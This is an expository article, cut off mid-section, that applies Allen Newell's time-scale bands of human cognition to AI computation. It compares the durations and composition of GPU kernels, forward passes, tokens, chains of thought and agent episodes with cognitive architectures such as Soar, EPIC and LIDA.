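# Newell's time-scale bands of cognition applied to AI computation

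## Newell's time scale of human action

Newell's time scale of human action is a table that sorts what people do by how long it takes, from an event inside a nerve cell that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second to undertakings that run for months. Allen Newell (1927–1992), an American researcher who helped found both artificial intelligence and cognitive science, published it in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. He divided the rows into four bands (biological, cognitive, rational and social) and held that each needs its own kind of theory. Newell explained in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992) that psychology had plenty of reliable findings and small theories, and that the book's wider aim was to argue for single theories that cover perception, thought and action together. His own example was Soar, a cognitive architecture, or model of the fixed mechanisms underneath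 all of a person's thinking, as opposed to what the person knows.

AI systems also nest small steps inside larger ones. A language model runs many small programs on a chip to produce one token (a word or part of a word), produces many tokens to reason through a problem, and may go through many rounds of reasoning to finish a job. Newell's scale helps with the question of which of these steps, if any, should be called deliberate, because he assigned that word to a specific level in a hierarchy of steps and gave his reasons.

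### The table

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who built a rival architecture to Soar, reprinted Newell's table in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (2002). Writing and editing a text provides an everyday example for every row.

| Seconds | Time unit | System | Band | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 microseconds | Organelle | Biological | A junction between two nerve cells releases its chemical signal |
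| 10⁻³ | 1 millisecond | Neuron | Biological | One nerve cell fires on its way to a finger muscle |
| 10⁻² | 10 milliseconds | Neural circuit | Biological | A group of cells registers the edge of a letter on the screen |
| 10⁻¹ | 100 milliseconds | Deliberate act | Cognitive | A typist picks the next key |
| 10⁰ | 1 second | Operation | Cognitive | The typist moves the cursor to a misspelt word |
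| 10¹ | 10 seconds | Unit task | Cognitive | The typist corrects the word and checks it |
| 10² | minutes | Task | Rational | Someone answers a short message |
| 10³ | 10 minutes | Task | Rational | Someone revises a page |
| 10⁴ | hours | Task | Rational | Someone drafts an essay |
| 10⁵ | days | (none) | Social | Colleagues comment on the draft |
| 10⁶ | weeks | (none) | Social | A committee agrees on a final text |
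| 10⁷ | months | (none) | Social | A class completes a writing course |

The time units are loose names for powers of ten. For example, 10⁴ seconds is a little under three hours, 10⁵ is just over a day, and 10⁷ is nearly four months. Newell gave distinct names to the levels up to ten seconds, called the next ones only "task", and left the longest unnamed.

The unit task came from Newell's earlier work with Stuart Card and Thomas Moran on how people use computers. Anderson recounts that they noticed people break a job into pieces of less than a minute and ignore the larger job while they work on one piece. For someone editing a page, inserting a line is one piece and correcting a word is another. A student solving an equation treats each rewriting of it as one piece. The division works because the pieces hardly depend on one another.

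Some writers who borrow the bands change their limits. *Exploring the Frontiers of LLMs in Psychological Applications* (2024), a review of the use of language models in psychology, puts everything from milliseconds up to one second in the biological level and starts the cognitive level at one second. A choice that takes a tenth of a second would therefore count as biological. Newell put the border ten times lower, at a tenth of a second, because of how the levels build on each other.

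### Levels, bands and the factor of ten

A system level is a layer of organisation whose parts are made of components from the layer below. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire. A circuit needs its neurons to exchange signals several times in sequence before it settles on a result, so it takes roughly 10 milliseconds. A process that needs several circuits to act in turn takes roughly 100 milliseconds, and each higher level in the table takes roughly ten times as long as the one below it.

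The factor of ten between levels is approximate. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) puts an elementary mental operation at 100 milliseconds and one step of problem solving at 2 seconds, a factor of twenty. The factor depends on serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. A circuit of a thousand neurons working in parallel therefore need not take longer than a circuit of ten.

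A band is a group of adjacent levels that one kind of theory describes best. West and Shaeen (2022), in *From Neurons to Culture*, explain the difference between levels and bands with Lego. Someone who joins bricks into shapes, and shapes into bigger shapes, creates new levels but can still describe everything in terms of shapes. If the builder then assembles the shapes into a working Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, a description in terms of shapes is still possible but misses what the machine does. Describing that requires the vocabulary of information processing, and the need for a new vocabulary marks a new band. Similarly, going from neuron to circuit crosses a level but stays within neuroscience, while going from circuit to deliberate act also crosses a band, because the useful description now includes goals, knowledge and choices.

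Levels also differ in how much they depend on the details of the levels below them. In a strong level, the present state of the level's own parts is enough to predict what happens next. Engineers design computers this way, which is why a programmer can ignore transistors until one fails. In a weak level, a good prediction also has to include events at lower levels. For example, a person's goals and knowledge don't account for slips of the tongue, memory lapses or the effects of drugs on behavior. West and Shaeen hold that the levels found in nature are mostly weak, and that nobody has settled how strong a level must be to count as one.

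### The real-time constraint

People have to respond to the world at the world's pace. A useful answer, a grab at a falling glass or a reply in conversation comes within about a second. Neural circuits take about 10 milliseconds per step. The division is short:

1 second ÷ 10 milliseconds = 100 steps = 10 × 10

With a factor of ten per level, a hundred steps leave room for two levels above the neural circuit. The processes that make behaviour cognitive, such as finding relevant knowledge, weighing it and choosing, must arise within those two levels. This is Newell's real-time constraint. Because of it, he could not start the cognitive band at one second, since cognitive behaviour must already be present by then.

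The constraint rules out many designs, and Newell and colleagues applied it to memory. A mind that searched its memory item by item, as a Turing machine moves along its tape, would run out of time before it found anything useful. Access to memory must therefore take roughly the same short time however much is stored. They proposed that recognition provides this access, with features of the present situation directly matching stored patterns and retrieving what is associated with them. Learning must also keep pace with experience, because experience arrives continuously and leaves no quiet period in which to process a backlog.

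Before Newell, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, used similar arithmetic to argue in 1982 that the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a simple task. Newell cited their paper. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) restated the argument as the "hundred-step rule" in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second, and neural elements take a few milliseconds per step, so the brain has time for about a hundred steps in sequence. The best AI programs for such tasks at the time needed millions of steps and were far less general.

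Both arguments give a figure of about a hundred steps, but the match is partly a coincidence. Feldman and colleagues counted steps of single neural elements within a few hundred milliseconds, while Newell counted steps of whole circuits within a full second. If he had counted steps of single neurons, he would have got a thousand. Both figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Feldman's group concluded that the brain must compute with enormous numbers of simple units in parallel, and that its knowledge must be stored in the pattern of connections, because one neuron can send another only a few bits at a time. Newell instead treated the shortage of time as a design requirement for a system that handles symbols.

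According to the 1987 report, electronic switches are about a million times faster than neurons, so a computer can fit far more steps into a second than a brain can. Duration is a fair guide to the number of sequential steps a person performs, but a poor one for a computer unless one also knows the speed of its parts.

### The deliberate act and deliberation

Newell's deliberate act is the smallest cognitive step in which a person uses available knowledge to select one operation over others. It takes about 100 milliseconds and doesn't require pondering. Unlike a reflex, which follows a fixed path, it lets the person's knowledge affect the choice.

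Soar shows how this might work. Its long-term memory consists of productions, which are rules of the form "if the situation looks like this, bring up that". A separate working memory holds the current situation. Each cycle has two phases:

- In the elaboration phase, every rule whose conditions match the situation fires, all at once. What these rules bring up may satisfy the conditions of further rules, and the process runs until nothing new fires. Some of the retrieved items are preferences, which mark a possible operation as acceptable, as unacceptable or as better than another.
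- In the decision phase, a fixed procedure compares the preferences and selects what to do next.

Newell and colleagues estimate that a single rule takes about 10 milliseconds and the whole cycle about 100. In Newell's table, the rule therefore corresponds to the neural circuit and the cycle to the deliberate act.

Sometimes the preferences do not determine a choice, for example because every option has been ruled out, or because two remain and nothing known favours either. Soar then reaches an impasse and automatically creates a subgoal to find out what would resolve it. It works on the subgoal by searching a problem space, which has a starting state, a set of operations that change it, and a desired state. The system may try an operation, examine the result, and drop it for another. This search is deliberation, which is composed of many deliberate acts and produces intermediate results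 that the thinker can compare, revise or drop. Each step in a problem space takes about 2 seconds, so deliberation takes seconds or longer, with no upper limit.

A famous experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg helps to mark the lower boundary. A subject sees a few letters, for instance H, P and Z, then a test letter such as Q, and must say as fast as possible whether it was among them. The response time is close to a straight line:

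time in milliseconds = 400 + 40 × (number of letters)

People take 520 milliseconds to respond when the set has three letters. Each additional letter adds 40 milliseconds whether or not the test letter was in the set, so people do not seem to stop when they find a match. This is also much faster than silently reciting the alphabet, which takes more than 100 milliseconds per letter. Newell and colleagues concluded that the comparisons cannot be separate deliberate acts. In Soar, all of them would have to happen within a single cycle, with one to three rules firing for each letter. Researchers still could not tell from the data whether the mind makes the comparisons one after another or all together. Even if it makes them one after another, the steps involve no choice, so they do not amount to deliberation, however many there are.

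Newell's distinction therefore depends on whether a process uses knowledge to select one operation over others, and whether it composes such selections into a search that it can revise. A knee-jerk reflex does neither. A typist picking the next key does only the first, and so performs a deliberate act. A writer who tries three openings for a paragraph, rereads them and goes back to the first one does both, and so deliberates. Duration is not one of the criteria, but in people it follows from them because of the speed at which neurons operate.

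In *Problem spaces language and connectionism issues for cognition* (1992), a commentary on Newell's book, the philosopher Patrick Suppes questioned whether all thinking is search. He suggested that the mind may consist of many distinct modules, only a few of which work on problem spaces, and gave language learning as a likely exception. This is a serious objection to Soar as a theory of the whole mind. It is a weaker objection to the two questions, which would still identify one kind of thinking, the kind people ordinarily call "deliberation".

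### How long a cycle takes in later architectures

Later models of the mind kept the idea of a basic cycle, but its length varied. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", which its supporters now call the Common Model of Cognition. It collects what the main cognitive architectures agree on. One of its assumptions is a cycle of about 50 milliseconds, with one deliberate action per cycle.

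David Kieras of the University of Michigan helped build EPIC, an architecture for fast, skilled performance that already used a 50-millisecond cycle. In *EPIC Lessons for the Proposed Standard Model of the Mind*, he accepted the 50 milliseconds but questioned the assumption that each cycle produces a "single deliberate action". In EPIC, every rule whose conditions hold fires in the same cycle, and all of their effects take place together. One rule might send a command to the hand while another updates working memory, so it is unclear whether the cycle contains one action or two.

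Kieras showed that whether rules fire one at a time or together depends largely on how they are written. Adding a rule for each combination that might fire together turns a set of EPIC rules into a system that fires one rule at a time. Five independent rules have 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible combinations, so the one-at-a-time version needs more rules, but it behaves identically. The assumption that rules fire one at a time therefore limits only how often the system's state changes, which is once per cycle. Kieras also denied that people can make only one choice at a time. Subjects with the right training and instructions can perform two simple tasks at once without interference, and he attributed most apparent bottlenecks to the senses, the muscles or the way experimenters set up the task.

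Newell and colleagues, who designed Soar, saw one-at-a-time choice differently. They described central cognition as a serial system on top of a great deal of parallel activity, and considered the seriality a design feature because a system that decides one thing at a time can stop itself from acting against its interests. The disagreement matters for how many deliberate acts fit into a tenth of a second, but much less for deliberation, because a search in which each choice depends on the last result has to run in sequence in EPIC too.

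LIDA has the longest cycle. This architecture is based on the theory that a mental content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) estimated the length of each phase from brain recordings and simulations. Recognising a stimulus takes the first 80 to 100 milliseconds. The conscious broadcast begins 200 to 280 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, and selecting an action takes another 60 to 110 milliseconds. Adding the last two ranges gives a cycle of 260 to 390 milliseconds. Deliberating, planning and solving unusual problems take several cycles, which may overlap as long as only one content is conscious at a time.

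| Architecture | Basic cycle | What one cycle selects |
|---|---|---|
| Soar | about 100 ms | One operation, by comparing preferences |
| Common Model | about 50 ms | One deliberate action |
| EPIC | about 50 ms | All actions whose rules match |
| LIDA | 260–390 ms | One internal or external action |

The figures differ by a factor of almost eight, partly because LIDA's is measured from the appearance of the stimulus and so includes perception. LIDA's action-selection phase alone takes 60 to 110 milliseconds, which is very close to what Newell meant by a deliberate act. In all four models, the basic choice takes a fraction of a second, and Soar and LIDA explicitly build deliberation out of many such choices.

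### What more time does to behaviour

Newell also claimed that further down the table, where a person has more time, behaviour depends more on goals and knowledge and less on the mechanism that links them. In a passage that Anderson quotes, Newell wrote that the solutions of any system with time to spare "will reflect whatever knowledge it has", and that observers will have less and less chance of working out what processing produced them.

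Newell and colleagues point out that a mind whose basic operations take 100 milliseconds cannot decide in a tenth of a millisecond whether two names are the same. In 100 milliseconds there is probably exactly one way to do it, since only one operation fits. In 100 seconds there are several ways, all of which give the right answer. An observer who knows the mechanism can predict the route in the 100-millisecond case. In the 100-second case the observer can predict only the answer, which is enough for most purposes. Bowdoin College's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a course guide to the book, notes that this can be read as a reason to study neurons, because short times constrain a theory, or as a reason to ignore them, because the interesting parts of thought take longer.

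Newell called this remaining description the knowledge level. A description at this level predicts a system's behavior from its goals and knowledge, without reference to its internal processing. It rests on what he called the principle of rationality, that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. West and Shaeen stress that this rationality is bounded, meaning the agent does its best with what it knows. The goals need not be conscious. In Soar, an end goal may exist only implicitly, in the chain of rules that fire, and it becomes a goal in the strict sense when someone describes the system at the knowledge level.

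In principle, the same description can fit a group. Newell wondered whether an organisation could count as one body of knowledge with one set of goals, but suspected that it would fall short because much less information can pass between people than between the parts of one brain. West and Shaeen contrast this with the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of a naval ship, whose crew as a whole knew how to sail it although no single member did.

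Newell thought the architecture became relatively unimportant in the rational band and irrelevant in the social band. Anderson disagreed in part, using the example of education, where the important changes take a hundred hours or more while laboratory psychologists measure effects of 10 milliseconds. The longer time is 36 million times the shorter, a difference of about seven and a half powers of ten. He split the question of how these time scales connect into separate theses. The Decomposition Thesis is that learning over a hundred hours consists of many brief learning events, each involving a small unit of knowledge. The Relevance Thesis is that attention to these small events can improve the large outcome. The first could be true without the second, just as a bridge consists of atoms but engineers don't use quantum mechanics to design it.

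Anderson's best evidence comes from cognitive tutors, computer programs that teach mathematics and programming. A tutor represents a course as about 500 rules, each roughly the size of a unit task, and tracks which rules a student has mastered. Students' mastery of single rules predicted how well they did on complex problems, which supports decomposition. Students also learned faster when feedback came at each ten-second step than when the same feedback covered larger pieces, and they gained from practice problems chosen to match their weak rules. These results support relevance down to about ten seconds, but the evidence below that is thin. Anderson believed that decomposition holds down to 10 milliseconds, but he could name only "a precious few cases" in which attention to such short events had improved anyone's learning.

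Much of this is compatible with Newell's claim, which is about what people will do given what they know, because the tutors deal with how people come to know it. Anderson's example from military training, in which pilots practise against simulated opponents, conflicts more sharply with the claim. The simulated pilot had to complete each unit task correctly and also perform the smaller actions within it as a human pilot would. Otherwise, trainees would learn to fight opponents unlike real ones. Whether a knowledge-level description is good enough therefore depends on what one wants to predict, and this will also be true of an AI agent that works for hours.

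One can compare five sizes of AI computation with this scale. A kernel launch starts one small program on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI arithmetic. Such a program typically performs one matrix multiplication. A forward pass runs the input through all of a network's layers once and consists of many kernel launches. In a language model, each forward pass predicts the next token, which is the unit of text, a word or part of one, that the model reads and writes. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model generates as text, token by token, before its answer. An agent episode is one whole run in which a model repeatedly acts through tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and reads the results until a task ends. One can place each of these in Newell's bands by how long it lasts (mapping by seconds) or by what it consists of and does (mapping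 by composition). The two methods agree for humans, because neurons set the pace for both, but they can disagree for AI, because computer chips run at a different pace.

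## How long each step of an AI computation takes

How long an AI step takes depends on the model, the chip, the software and the number of people using the system at that moment. This section uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as an example. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model of this size typically has 80 layers. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released for anyone to download, is one such model, so there are measurements to check the arithmetic against. Many larger models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

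### From a kernel to a token

Starting and stopping a kernel takes time in which the chip does no useful work. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, timed a dummy kernel that did nothing but sleep. They used an H100, the Nvidia chip behind many published measurements. A launch cost 2.1 microseconds, or 1.3 if they recorded a sequence of launches in advance and replayed it. Real kernels cost more, because each has to wait for the slowest part of the previous one and then for its own data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeMegakernel*, measured the kernels that do a model's matrix multiplications and found that their durations fit a simple formula almost perfectly:

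kernel time = 4.63 microseconds + (bytes to read ÷ memory speed)

So 5 microseconds per launch is a fair round figure, and it comes on top of the time for reading data.

The number of kernels per layer varies with the software. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) counts about 10 per layer, which makes 283 launches per token for a model with 28 layers. *Fleet* (2026) puts the total at almost 250 for 36 layers, or about 7 per layer. A 70-billion-parameter model usually runs on several chips, which also have to exchange partial results. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, assume three exchanges per layer. Twelve kernels per layer is therefore plausible for the example:

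80 layers × 12 kernels = 960 launches

960 launches × 5 microseconds = 4.8 milliseconds

With eight chips the total stays the same, because all eight launch their kernels at the same time.

The chips must also read every weight from memory once per pass. At two bytes per weight, that is 140 gigabytes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100's memory speed as 3.35 terabytes per second, so eight of them manage about 27:

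140 gigabytes ÷ 27 terabytes per second = 5.2 milliseconds

The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the model's weights from memory. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) compares the two for a model with 7 billion parameters on an older chip. The chip's arithmetic units could process around 10,000 tokens per second, but its memory can supply the weights for only about 145 passes through the model per second.

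Davies and colleagues combine these quantities in one formula:

pass time = the longer of (arithmetic, memory reading) + delays that nothing hides

If none of the launch time overlaps with reading, the example takes 5.2 + 4.8 = 10 milliseconds per pass, or 100 tokens per second. Measured speeds are mostly lower. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of test results, gives 18.6 milliseconds per token for Llama 3.3 70B with a single user. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* covers speeds from 19 to 97 tokens per second per user, or 53 to 10 milliseconds per token. The 10-millisecond estimate omits scheduling and the time for attention over earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. A realistic speed for the example is 60 tokens per second, which gives 17 milliseconds per token, 0.2 milliseconds per layer and 17 microseconds per kernel, including its launch.

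*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) arrives at a similar figure, but the bottleneck is communication between chips. It calculates a minimum of 242 microseconds per layer and 14.76 milliseconds for all 61 layers. With a faster connection, the minimum for all 61 layers drops to 0.82 milliseconds.

The H100 is no longer current. Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in a single quarter (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 19.2 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA. One chip can therefore hold the whole example model and read it in 7.3 milliseconds, and eight chips can read it in 0.9 milliseconds. If each kernel launch still takes 5 microseconds, eight Rubin chips would spend five times as long starting kernels as reading weights. Storing each weight in 4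 bits instead of the example's 16 would cut the reading time to a quarter on any of these chips.

Smaller models are faster on the same hardware. On one H100, Li and colleagues measured 1.2 milliseconds per token for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9.5 milliseconds for one with 13 billion, using software they had tuned for each model.

### From a token to a team of agents

A sentence of 25 tokens takes the example model 0.4 seconds, and a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes 167 seconds, or nearly 3 minutes. Many chains are much shorter. Li and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter model an arithmetic problem about planting flowers. On an ordinary serving program, the model wrote a correct worked solution of 87 tokens in a third of a second, at 3.9 milliseconds per token. On their own software, each token took only 3.8 milliseconds, but the model wrote 102 tokens, so the answer took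 slightly longer.

Agents also spend time waiting for tools. In one round of tool use, the model writes a request, waits for the tool and reads the result. Writing a 300-token request would take the example model 5 seconds. The tool might then take a few milliseconds to open a file or an hour to run a large set of tests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of "turns" in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. It can contain many rounds of tool use, so it is either a complete agent episode or part of one. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. Jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses logs from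 Claude Code sessions, shows a similar pattern, with a median of one minute, 1 percent of sessions longer than 27 minutes and 0.1 percent longer than 94 minutes.

The five hours in headlines about agents doing "five-hour tasks" are the time a person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that this measures how hard the tasks are. An agent may finish such a task much sooner, so its place on Newell's scale has to be based on its own running time.

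Teams of agents can work for hours without human involvement, according to Anthropic. Running several agents at once shortens the elapsed time. If ten agents split a job and finish it in an hour, they have done ten hours of computation in total.

| Step | Typical duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel launch | 1.3–5 µs, or about 17 µs with the kernel's work | Spector and colleagues; Li and colleagues; example |
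| One layer | 0.2 ms | Example |
| Forward pass that writes one token | 1–20 ms with one user | Li and colleagues; NVIDIA |
| Token | 10–53 ms for a 70B model | SemiAnalysis |
| Sentence of 25 tokens | 0.4 s | Example |
| Round of tool use | 5 s plus the tool's own time | Example, with 300 tokens |
| Chain of thought of 10,000 tokens | 3 minutes | Example |
| Agent episode | 45 s at the median, over 45 minutes for the longest | Anthropic |
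| Team of agents | Hours | Anthropic |

### Why one token is not always one pass

In the example, each pass produces one token for one user. This is the simplest way for a language model to generate text, but real systems differ from it in several ways.

A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel because they exist from the start, and a single pass may take in thousands. When the model writes an answer, each new token depends on the one before, so the passes have to happen in sequence. In NVIDIA's test with one user, the first token of the answer took 407 milliseconds to appear, 22 times as long as each later one, because the model had to read the prompt first. Reading also keeps the chip busier. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) estimates that for a model of 8 billion parameters, launch overhead takes up 30 percent of the time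 when writing and 1.3 percent when reading a new prompt.

Batching lets one pass serve many users. Once a weight has been fetched from memory, the chip can apply it to hundreds of conversations almost as easily as to one. In *We Bought the Whole GPU*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s with 8,192 sequences in a batch and produced 31,516 tokens per second, which works out to about 0.26 seconds per pass. That is fifteen times as long as in the example, and each sequence received only about four tokens per second. With 1,024 sequences, the pass took 55 milliseconds. Providers therefore choose between answering each user faster and producing more answers in total.

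Batching can also make reading and writing speeds look similar in figures for a whole data centre, because each writing pass serves many users. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each of DeepSeek's chips processes 4,026 prompt tokens per second, excluding those whose results it can reuse from earlier requests, and writes 1,850, a ratio of only about two.

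Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass of the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks the whole draft in a single pass, the way it processes a prompt, and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that a good setup, with an 8-billion-parameter model drafting for a 70-billion-parameter one, can halve the time per token. DeepSeek-V3 does something similar without a separate model, by predicting two tokens at once. The second token is accepted 85 to 90 percent of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

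Programmers can also merge all the kernels of a pass into one, called a megakernel. Spector and colleagues did this for a model of 1 billion parameters and got a pass below 1 millisecond on an H100 and below 0.68 milliseconds on its successor, the B200. Li and colleagues had AI coding agents write megakernels for 14 setups with models of up to 13 billion parameters. On average, these were 1.21 times as fast as a standard serving program that starts hundreds of kernels per token. Cohere (2026) has since built a complete serving system around a megakernel because a standard program ran one of its models at 185 tokens per second when the memory would have allowed about 470.

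Merging kernels does not always make a pass faster. In *Understanding GPU Megakernels* (2026), a version with carefully arranged separate kernels took 5.7 percent less time per pass than one of the megakernels it was based on, and matched another. A pass can do essentially the same computation with one kernel or several hundred, depending on how programmers have packaged it.

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks or random tokens and improves the whole block over several passes, instead of generating one token at a time. Each pass can change many tokens, and the final choice of a token may depend on many passes.

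### Two ways to place the steps

Mapping steps by seconds requires a rule for durations that fall between Newell's rows. The rows are powers of ten, so the natural border between two of them is about 3.2 times the lower one. A step that takes 3.2 to 32 milliseconds therefore counts as a neural circuit, and one that takes 32 to 320 milliseconds counts as a deliberate act. Mapping by composition instead requires judging which row a step most resembles.

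| Step | By seconds | By composition |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel (17 µs) | Below the lowest row | Part of a neural circuit |
| Layer (0.2 ms) | Organelle | Neural circuit |
| Pass that writes one token (17 ms) | Neural circuit | Possibly a deliberate act |
| Sentence (0.4 s) | Operation | Short series of token choices |
| Round of tool use (from 5 s) | Unit task or longer | Unit task |
| Chain of thought (3 minutes) | Task | Deliberation, if it compares and revises |
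| Agent episode (45 s to 45 minutes) | Task | Task |
| Team of agents (hours) | Task | Social band |

A forward pass is arguably a deliberate act because it resembles one cycle of Soar. The weights correspond to Soar's rules, and the text so far corresponds to its working memory. The pass scores every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 in Llama 3.3, and a short procedure then picks one. A deliberate act on Newell's scale can be this small, since a typist's choice of the next key is one. But for many tokens there is almost nothing to choose. After "United States of", the next token is nearly certain to be "America", so it is a stretch to say that the model selected one operation over others.

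If choosing a token counts as a deliberate act, the example model takes 17 milliseconds per act, about six times as fast as the 100 milliseconds Newell gives for a person. A chain of 10,000 tokens would then correspond to 1,000 seconds of human thought, or about 17 minutes. The two mappings differ by less than a factor of ten for this model, but that is enough to move the pass into a different band.

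The difference is much larger in other setups. A pass of the 1-billion-parameter model on a B200 takes less than 0.68 milliseconds, which puts it in the same row as a single neuron. The 70-billion-parameter model takes 93 milliseconds per token in NVIDIA's test with 100 simultaneous requests, which puts a pass in the row for deliberate acts. Reading a prompt takes 407 milliseconds, which counts as an operation. Passes through the same kind of network fall in four different rows.

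Poor software can have the same effect. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) timed three models of about 7 billion parameters in a general-purpose software library. With a short text, one pass took 47 to 48 milliseconds for all three. With 16,000 tokens of text, LLaMA 7B took 156 milliseconds, and nearly all of the increase came from the library copying the model's entire record of earlier tokens at every step. Other programs avoid this copying. Classified by duration, the slow version falls at Newell's deliberate-act level and an efficient one could fall at the neural-circuit level, although both choose the next token in the same way.

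The band a chain of thought falls in also depends on how fast the model writes. At 1.2 milliseconds per token, a small model writes 10,000 tokens in 12 seconds, about the length of a unit task in the cognitive band. The 70-billion-parameter model takes nearly 3 minutes to write the same number, which puts its chain in the rational band. Newell argued that behaviour depends more on goals and knowledge at longer time scales because the system can fit in more processing. Both chains contain the same number of passes, so the extra time alone doesn't show that the larger model's behaviour depends more on its goals and knowledge.

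One difficulty with mapping by composition is deciding what to count. A pass that reads a thousand-token prompt leads to only one choice, the first token of the answer. A pass over a batch of 8,192 sequences makes 8,192 unrelated choices. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes a token and a large one accepts it, so the choice involves both. The choice of a token for a particular text is therefore a better unit than the pass. In the simplest case, each pass makes one such choice, so treating the two as the same is usually harmless.

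A team of AI agents can fall into different bands by composition and by duration. Its members exchange messages and may know different things, like members of a human group, so its composition places it in the social band. But Newell's social band begins at about a day, and a team of agents can finish in hours. Its duration would then place its work on the same time scale as one person drafting an essay.

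### How far apart the steps are

Newell's tenfold spacing comes from the way biological parts interact, and nothing comparable sets the spacing in AI. In the example, a forward pass consists of 960 kernels, so it takes about a thousand times as long as one kernel. A chain of thought consists of 10,000 tokens, so it takes about ten thousand times as long as one token. A forward pass and a token take the same time in ordinary generation. The order of the steps can also vary. The median Claude Code turn lasts 45 seconds, which would fit at most 2,700 tokens at 60 tokens per second, so a typical agent episode may be shorter than one long chain of thought.

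Layers and sentences fill some of the gaps:

12 kernels per layer × 80 layers per pass × 25 tokens per sentence × 400 sentences per chain = 9.6 million kernels per chain

The longest step takes almost ten million times as long as the shortest, a range of about seven powers of ten. Newell's scale would divide that range into seven jumps, each of about a factor of ten. The AI version has four jumps, and only the one from kernel to layer is close to a factor of ten.

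The layer is the strongest candidate for a real level. Each layer needs the output of the one before it, so the example model's 80 layers must run in sequence, and their number stays the same however programmers divide them into kernels. But designers choose the number of layers, and it varies between models. Spector and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model has 16, and DeepSeek-V3 has 61. At 60 tokens per second, the example model runs 4,800 layers in sequence every second, compared with the hundred steps that Newell allowed a neural circuit.

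Sentences are a weaker candidate because a full stop is just another token, and the network runs the same kind of pass before and after it. A sentence may still serve a purpose in the reasoning, such as stating a plan or correcting an error, but that depends on what the model wrote and can't be determined from the sentence's length alone. The 400-fold gap between a sentence and a long chain also leaves room for an intermediate unit, which could be one attempt at a problem that the model might then check and abandon. If an attempt ran to 20 sentences, the chain would contain 20 attempts, and both steps would be much closer to Newell's factor of ten.

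Rounds of tool use have clearer boundaries. The model stops writing, another program runs, and the result is added to the text that the model reads on its next pass. A round of 300 tokens is as long as 12 sentences, and a 45-second turn can fit nine such rounds if the tools respond instantly. Both numbers are close to ten, but they depend on the assumed 300 tokens. A 45-minute turn could fit 540 of these rounds, so there would again be a large gap between the length of a round and the length of a turn, unless the agent divided its work into pieces larger than a round.

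## The view that a single forward pass deliberates

The forward pass is the smallest AI step that anyone could plausibly call deliberate, because it is the smallest that ends in a choice. The choice also draws on knowledge, as Newell required of a deliberate act. The example model uses all of its weights to score the candidates for each token, so anything it learned in training can affect which one it chooses.

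Some passes also seem to contain a short train of thought. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. It reports that the model "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" inside a pass before it outputs a token, and that it can prepare several possible endings for a line of verse before it writes the first word. On this view, the written text only shows the result of thinking that already happened inside the network.

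### How layers share their results

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps a long list of numbers for every token in the text. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, define it as the running sum of everything the layers have output at that token:

list after a layer = list before the layer + what the layer writes

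At the start, the list encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then updates it twice. The attention part compares the current token's list with those of earlier tokens and copies information from the best matches. The feedforward part works on one token at a time, and when it finds a certain pattern in the list, it adds another. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

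Because layers add to the residual stream, layer 50 can still read what layer 10 wrote, unless a layer in between cancelled it by adding its negative. The residual stream therefore works as a shared scratch memory during the pass. The philosopher Klein (2025) points out in *What Do Language Models Model?* that the weights are the same for every text, so whatever the model represents about a particular text has to be in the residual stream.

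Such a memory is enough to answer a two-step question. Lindsey's group had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of whichever state Dallas is in, and it answered "Austin". In outline, a pass could do this as follows:

1. An early layer reads "Dallas" and writes a pattern that stands for Texas.
2. Attention brings the patterns for "Texas" and "capital" together at the last token.
3. A later layer reads both and writes a pattern that raises the score of "Austin".

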